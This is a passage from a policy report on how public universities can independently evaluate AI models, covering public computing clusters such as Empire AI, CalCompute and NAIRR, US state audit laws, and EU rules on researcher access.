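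Meta clearly influenced the choice of questions in the Meta project, since it refused to let academics test new feeds. The wider pattern in social media research is consistent with the same influence but doesn't prove it. The last of the four constraints, a university protecting a partner it has advertised, doesn't appear in any of these cases. They are a poor test of it, though, because most involved individual researchers or separate organisations, not campuses with a large contract to defend.

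The social media cases also show that a company's actions can distort research even when no contract clause restricts the researchers and they aren't worried about upsetting the company. Facebook left half of its American users out of one dataset, and in another case changed its feed while academics were comparing it with a different one. Outsiders needed a second source of data to notice either problem. Similarly, an AI developer could have good reasons to adjust a closed model's filters halfway through a university's test, and the university might then report results averaged across two different versions of the product.

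A lab can partly protect itself by repeating some of the test. In the Vietnamese chemistry example, it could ask 50 of the 300 questions on the first day and again on the last. If the model refused 90% of them at first and 60% later, something had probably changed, though 50 questions are too few to reveal a shift of a few points. Repeating questions wouldn't help if the developer recognised the university's account and treated it differently throughout. A colleague with no link to the project could check for that by asking the same questions through an ordinary paid account.

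## Whether public clusters and legal rights of access remove the dependence

A state that doesn't want its universities to depend on AI companies can buy computers for the universities or pass a law requiring the companies to give outside testers access to their models. New York and California have started on both. Public computers don't give researchers access to closed models, though, and the American laws passed so far do little to help universities get it.

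| | Empire AI (New York) | CalCompute (California) | NAIRR pilot (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state, member institutions and philanthropists | Nobody yet | Federal agencies and companies |
| Who owns the machines | The state owns the facility | The law calls for a "fully owned" platform | Federally funded centres and companies |
| Who governs it | A non-profit board, mostly from member universities | A planned 14-member consortium would design it | The National Science Foundation (NSF), with other agencies |
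| Who allocates time | Each member institution | Undecided | Federal programme staff and reviewers |
| Company role | NVIDIA sells it hardware and software | The law allows partnerships and donations | NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and others donate |
| Use for safety or evaluation | No published share, but a new testing centre will use it | None yet | No published share, but OpenAI reserved some credits for it |

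### Empire AI

Empire AI's ten members include New York's two public university systems, the State University of New York (SUNY) and the City University of New York (CUNY), as well as private universities such as Columbia and Cornell. The law behind it, *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (New York State Senate, 2024), provides for a state-owned facility at the University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus, to be run by a non-profit consortium.

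Two systems, Alpha and Beta, are already working. Alpha has 192 GPUs and Beta has 288, according to Columbia University's guide for researchers, *Empire AI*. Together they have nearly twice as many as the Center for AI Safety's cluster.

Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, chairs Empire AI's board. Most of the listed members come from universities, and none is listed as representing an AI developer. But one member's affiliation is given only as "Tech Executive", and another member comes from the investment firm B Capital. Starting in May 2027, the state must publish a yearly report that names Empire AI's private-sector partners, according to Counsel Stack's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2026). This should make it easier for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest.

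Empire AI's member institutions decide which of their researchers get computing time. At the University at Albany, for example, the IT department reviews requests for eligibility and "project fit", according to UAlbany's *Empire AI Access Request*. No AI company has a vote, whereas OpenAI had one at Michigan. The main restriction is that the researcher in charge of a project must work for a member institution, so a professor at a public university in Ohio would need a partner in New York.

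The amounts are large enough for serious evaluation. A Columbia project can start with up to 2,000 service units, and an hour on one Alpha GPU uses one unit. An open-weight model with 400 billion parameters would fit on 16 of these GPUs, so the lab could run it for 125 hours, or about five days. Columbia pays half the price, and the lab pays the other $500. The machines also have fast connections between them, which the idle GPUs on the National Research Platform may lack.

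The public systems benefit less from the basic allocation. According to Columbia's guide, every institution receives 700,000 units a year, even though SUNY has 64 campuses. A 2025 expansion improved this somewhat by widening access for researchers at Albany, Binghamton, Buffalo and Stony Brook, SUNY reports.

Few of the known Empire AI projects are evaluations. Columbia's examples of project categories include generative AI and scientific discovery, but not safety. The University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) mentions early-childhood education, drug discovery, wildfire prediction and quantum materials. According to TheWrap, New York University researchers used Empire AI's first machine to detect deepfakes, but that work, though related to safety, doesn't measure how a model behaves. Evaluators may well be using Empire AI for projects listed under a broader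 heading.

### New York's testing centre

On November 10, 2026, New York launched a centre at Binghamton University, a SUNY campus, to test powerful AI systems on Empire AI. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) reports more than 80 researchers from across the state, with interim directors from Columbia and Cornell Tech. Governor Hochul's office (2026) put initial funding at $30 million from donors led by Secunda, a Binghamton graduate, and $25 million from the state.

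This is probably the closest any state has come to paying a public university to do independent evaluation. One per cent of the $55 million would pay for 220 of the $2,500 agent tests in the earlier example. The centre doesn't need an AI company's credits, so it could publish a damaging result without risking next year's award.

But Empire AI can't run ChatGPT or Claude unless OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the weights. To test a closed model in the ordinary way, the centre would have to buy access under the developer's terms, which in OpenAI's case include the ban on unsolicited safety testing. It would need a separate agreement to examine the model's internals.

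The state might also help through its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large AI developers to submit detailed safety frameworks explaining how they manage serious risks. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Hochul's office hopes the centre's researchers will scrutinise these frameworks. If a framework described a test for dangerous chemistry advice, the researchers could run a similar test on the developer's public model and compare the results. They couldn't check a promise about a model that the developer uses only internally.

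### CalCompute

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, calls for a public computing cluster named CalCompute, which has not yet been built. It would have its own staff and be housed within the University of California if possible. A 14-member consortium would write the plan for it. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research website, four members would come from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations and three from groups such as consumer advocates. The other four would be technology experts, and the text does not bar the state from choosing people who work for AI companies.

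The plan must describe any proposed partnerships with technology companies. If the University of California hosts CalCompute, it can accept private donations, and the law doesn't exclude donations from AI developers. A developer might then help pay for machines that researchers use to test its open-weight models, though that would be less worrying than a gift of credits.

The law also makes the scheme depend on the legislature funding it. In May 2026, *What the Consortium Does*, a page by the campaign group UC CalCompute Coalition, reported that nobody had appointed the consortium because the money hadn't come. The plan is due on January 1, 2027, but in August the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* still showed no filing. If the legislature hasn't provided the money by January, the deadline won't have taken effect, and the state can miss it without breaking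 the law.

A non-profit that calls itself CalCompute promises to deliver the plan on time. It says it isn't a government agency but claims "the mandate" to do the work. The law gives that work to the state's consortium, so the group's plan would have no more official standing than any other advocate's advice. The group's fundraising page is more specific about evaluation than the law. It asked for $10,000 for computing, partly to benchmark models, replicate published findings and run adversarial tests on open-weight models. The law doesn't reserve any of the public cluster's capacity for such work.

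California's community colleges may move faster. They have asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). If a college used the network to run an open-weight chatbot for its students, a researcher would need only the college's permission to test the exact product students used, including its filters. However, the college would then have an interest in defending its own product.

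### The federal programme and New Jersey's hub

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) relied on companies from the beginning. When NSF launched the pilot in January 2024, NVIDIA pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts.

Of these programmes, OpenAI's offer is the clearest example of company support reserved for evaluation. It could pay for 400 of the $2,500 agent tests. Researchers applied through a federal programme, which gave them some independence from the company, but they still depended on OpenAI for both the credits and the models.

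By September 2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams, and NSF planned to make it more permanent. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* reported that the agency would spend $35 million a year for up to five years on a centre to run it. Katie Antypas, the NSF official in charge of the plan, called the contributions of private and government partners "critical", so NSF evidently expected to keep relying on companies.

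Replacing those contributions would cost far more. An earlier roadmap called for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*. That is about $430 million a year, or 12 times the planned budget of the operations centre. A bill to establish NAIRR in law had bipartisan support, but Congress hadn't passed it by September 2025.

New Jersey gave companies a bigger role. Microsoft and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, founded the New Jersey AI Hub with Princeton University and the state's economic development authority. It opened in 2025 to promote research, jobs and start-ups, and the four partners expected to invest more than $72 million over time. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, which is also a CoreWeave customer. If a lab at Rutgers, the state's main public university, used the hub to test ChatGPT, two of the hub's four founders would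 have a financial interest in the result. At Empire AI, the most obvious company with such an interest is a supplier with no known seat on the board.

### Chips and closed models

NVIDIA supplies both the GPUs and much of the software for Beta, and it runs training sessions for Empire AI's users. A publicly owned cluster still depends on its supplier for repairs, updates and the next generation of machines.

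For most evaluators, depending on NVIDIA is a much smaller problem than depending on OpenAI. NVIDIA can't easily stop a lab from using a GPU that the state has bought, and it is rarely the company under test. It isn't completely neutral, because it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and publishes its own open-weight models. But it sells chips to almost everyone in the industry, so it would have little to gain from punishing a university for a critical paper about one customer.

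A developer could in theory install a closed model on a public cluster to let researchers study its internals, but security concerns make this unlikely. More than 300 people use Empire AI, and Columbia tells its researchers not to put sensitive data on it. Part of Empire AI's Beta system may soon meet the standards for health records, but protecting a leading model's weights from a foreign intelligence service would be much harder. Researchers would more likely have to work on the developer's premises or in a small, separate facility.

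Universities could get some permissions more easily by negotiating for them when they buy AI products. The University of California announced its new OpenAI licence on November 19, but a spokesperson, Stett Holbrook, then told CalMatters that the purchasing amendment wasn't final, so the university could still ask for a clause allowing its researchers to test the product's safety.

### American audit laws

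Legislatures could require access instead of leaving universities to negotiate for it. Four sets of rules would have very different effects on a public university lab.

| Rules | Could the lab take part? | What access would it gain? | Could it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Perhaps, as a financially independent auditor | Whatever the developer provides for a yearly audit, from 2028 | Probably only what the audit contract allowed |
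| California SB 813 | Yes, if the state designated it | None by right | Yes, for its own research; a contract could restrict paid work |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Yes, if a regulator approved it | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Yes, it would have to |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, if a developer selected it | Free access to released models, including versions with fewer safeguards | Yes, usually after a delay of no more than 30 business days |

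Illinois's law, enacted in July 2026, is the strictest of the American laws. From 2028 it requires large AI developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of these companies, but that the law doesn't specify who designates them. Developers will presumably choose their own auditors from those that qualify.

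A strong computer science department might be competent to carry out part of an audit, but its financial independence could be harder to show. If the university had a research grant or free credits from OpenAI, OpenAI's rivals might object to being audited by it, and critics might object to it auditing OpenAI. A partnership worth a few hundred thousand dollars could rule out a university as an auditor, even if the professors doing the audit received none of the money.

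An audit also differs from research in that the auditor checks what the law requires, while a professor can follow an unexpected result. A developer that replaces its model every 120 days will release about three models between annual audits. An auditor who reads confidential safety records will probably have to sign an agreement that limits publication, and many public universities couldn't accept those terms.

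California's SB 813, from September 2026, lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods" to the Government Operations Agency, which is also responsible for CalCompute's consortium. A University of California lab might qualify, and the status could make its reports more persuasive. But developers don't have to let verifiers evaluate anything. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, but Kalkar and colleagues don't describe any right of access under it either.

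Connecticut has tried to give companies a reason to open their systems to outsiders voluntarily. Its pilot scheme can approve up to five verifiers, and a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it also gives them a strong reason to prefer a lenient verifier.

Congress could change these rules. A bill introduced in July 2026 would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by federally licensed verifiers. A separate discussion draft would override some state AI laws. A university that set up an auditing unit to meet Illinois's rules might have to start again under federal ones.

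Kalkar and colleagues propose a stronger system in which an oversight body would approve the evaluator's requests for information. If a company still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company therefore couldn't pass the evaluation by hiding its worst records. But only the company, the oversight body and, where necessary, a regulator or court would see the full report. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator had examined, the overall result and its limitations.

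A short audit statement might be enough for a customer who wants to know whether a product passed, but other scientists couldn't repeat the work from it. Even a very good audit system would therefore leave a gap for university research.

Legal authority also doesn't guarantee useful data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer such requests. The agency didn't provide credible, complete data on time, so the auditors couldn't do their work properly.

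### European rights of access

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers something closer to a right of access. A university researcher applies to a national regulator and must disclose the project's funding, show independence from commercial interests and explain how the team will protect the data. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The platform can object and offer alternatives, but the regulator decides whether to accept them. This process would have helped a team like the one at Princeton that gave up its study when Facebook refused to change the contract.

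Researchers who use this route must commit to making their results public free of charge, whereas some of OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors required written approval for any publication. The law doesn't limit applicants to European universities, so a lab at the University of Washington could apply if its study concerned risks in the EU.

The law was written for social media, however, and covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot as one of these services or the chatbot is part of one, as Grok is part of X. The law provides access to data about a service but doesn't give permission to attack a model or look at its weights.

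For some research questions, that data would be more useful than an API account. The Vietnamese chemistry test measures how a model answers questions the lab wrote, while a platform's records might show how often real users ask for dangerous instructions and how often they get them. Privacy rules would probably limit such a study to totals or to work in a secure facility.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what an evaluator of closed models needs. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code's safety chapter has two provisions on outside evaluators.

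Before releasing a model with serious risks, a company should generally have both its own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate it. After release, the company should give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version, its reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The lab in the chemistry example could then find out how the product responds to users and what the model would output if someone got past the filters.

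The code also protects publication. A company that has signed it promises not to retaliate against these evaluators for their tests or findings if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. The company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless publishing them would make a serious risk worse. If the lab took 30 days to test a new model and then reported the results, it could publish by about day 72. If the company replaced its model every 120 days, it would still be selling the tested model for nearly seven more weeks.

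The University of California could accept a delay of that length, since its campuses often allow sponsors 60 days. The code is therefore a better starting point for a university contract than most agreements between AI companies and specialist evaluators.

But a lab can't demand access under the code. The developer sets the criteria and selects the evaluators, so it could choose people it expects to be friendly. It can also skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed. The code mainly covers the most serious dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so the chemistry test would probably fit but the nursing benchmark wouldn't.

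### Relying on governments

A lab that replaces company support with public support risks losing it to political decisions. In July 2025 the Trump administration froze $584 million in research grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, over allegations that included antisemitism on campus. The Daily Bruin (2026) reports that a federal judge restored most of the money in August and September. In November a judge ruled in another case that the administration couldn't freeze the university system's federal research funding or threaten to.

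AI evaluation did not cause the freeze, but an evaluator at the university could still have lost money. A government can put far more pressure on a public university than a company that donates credits can. But the university can challenge the government in court, as this case shows, while a professor whose free credits run out usually has no legal claim to more.

State governments also have leverage over public universities. The University of California received about $4.9 billion from the state's general fund in 2025–26, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026). If a governor wanted an AI company to build a data centre in the state, a university president could feel uneasy about a study critical of that company, even if the governor never mentioned it. Brandi Geurkink, who leads the Coalition for Independent Technology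 Research, told Tech Brew that public computing programmes need safeguards for independence from both government and companies.

Governor Hochul launched the Binghamton centre to hold large technology companies accountable, so a damaging report about OpenAI would probably be welcome. A report that found the RAISE Act was having no effect might be less welcome. Long-term funding and an independent process for choosing projects would help, and a public university could commit to both in writing more easily than a company could.

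Public projects are also slow. In February 2025, Empire AI (2025) expected its full computing centre to be complete in 2026. The state broke ground in November 2026, and the University at Buffalo now expects the centre to be running in late summer 2028. If developers replace their models every 120 days, they will release about five more generations before then. Researchers can use Alpha and Beta in the meantime, but a state that wants evaluations of closed models sooner could fund API access along with GPU time.
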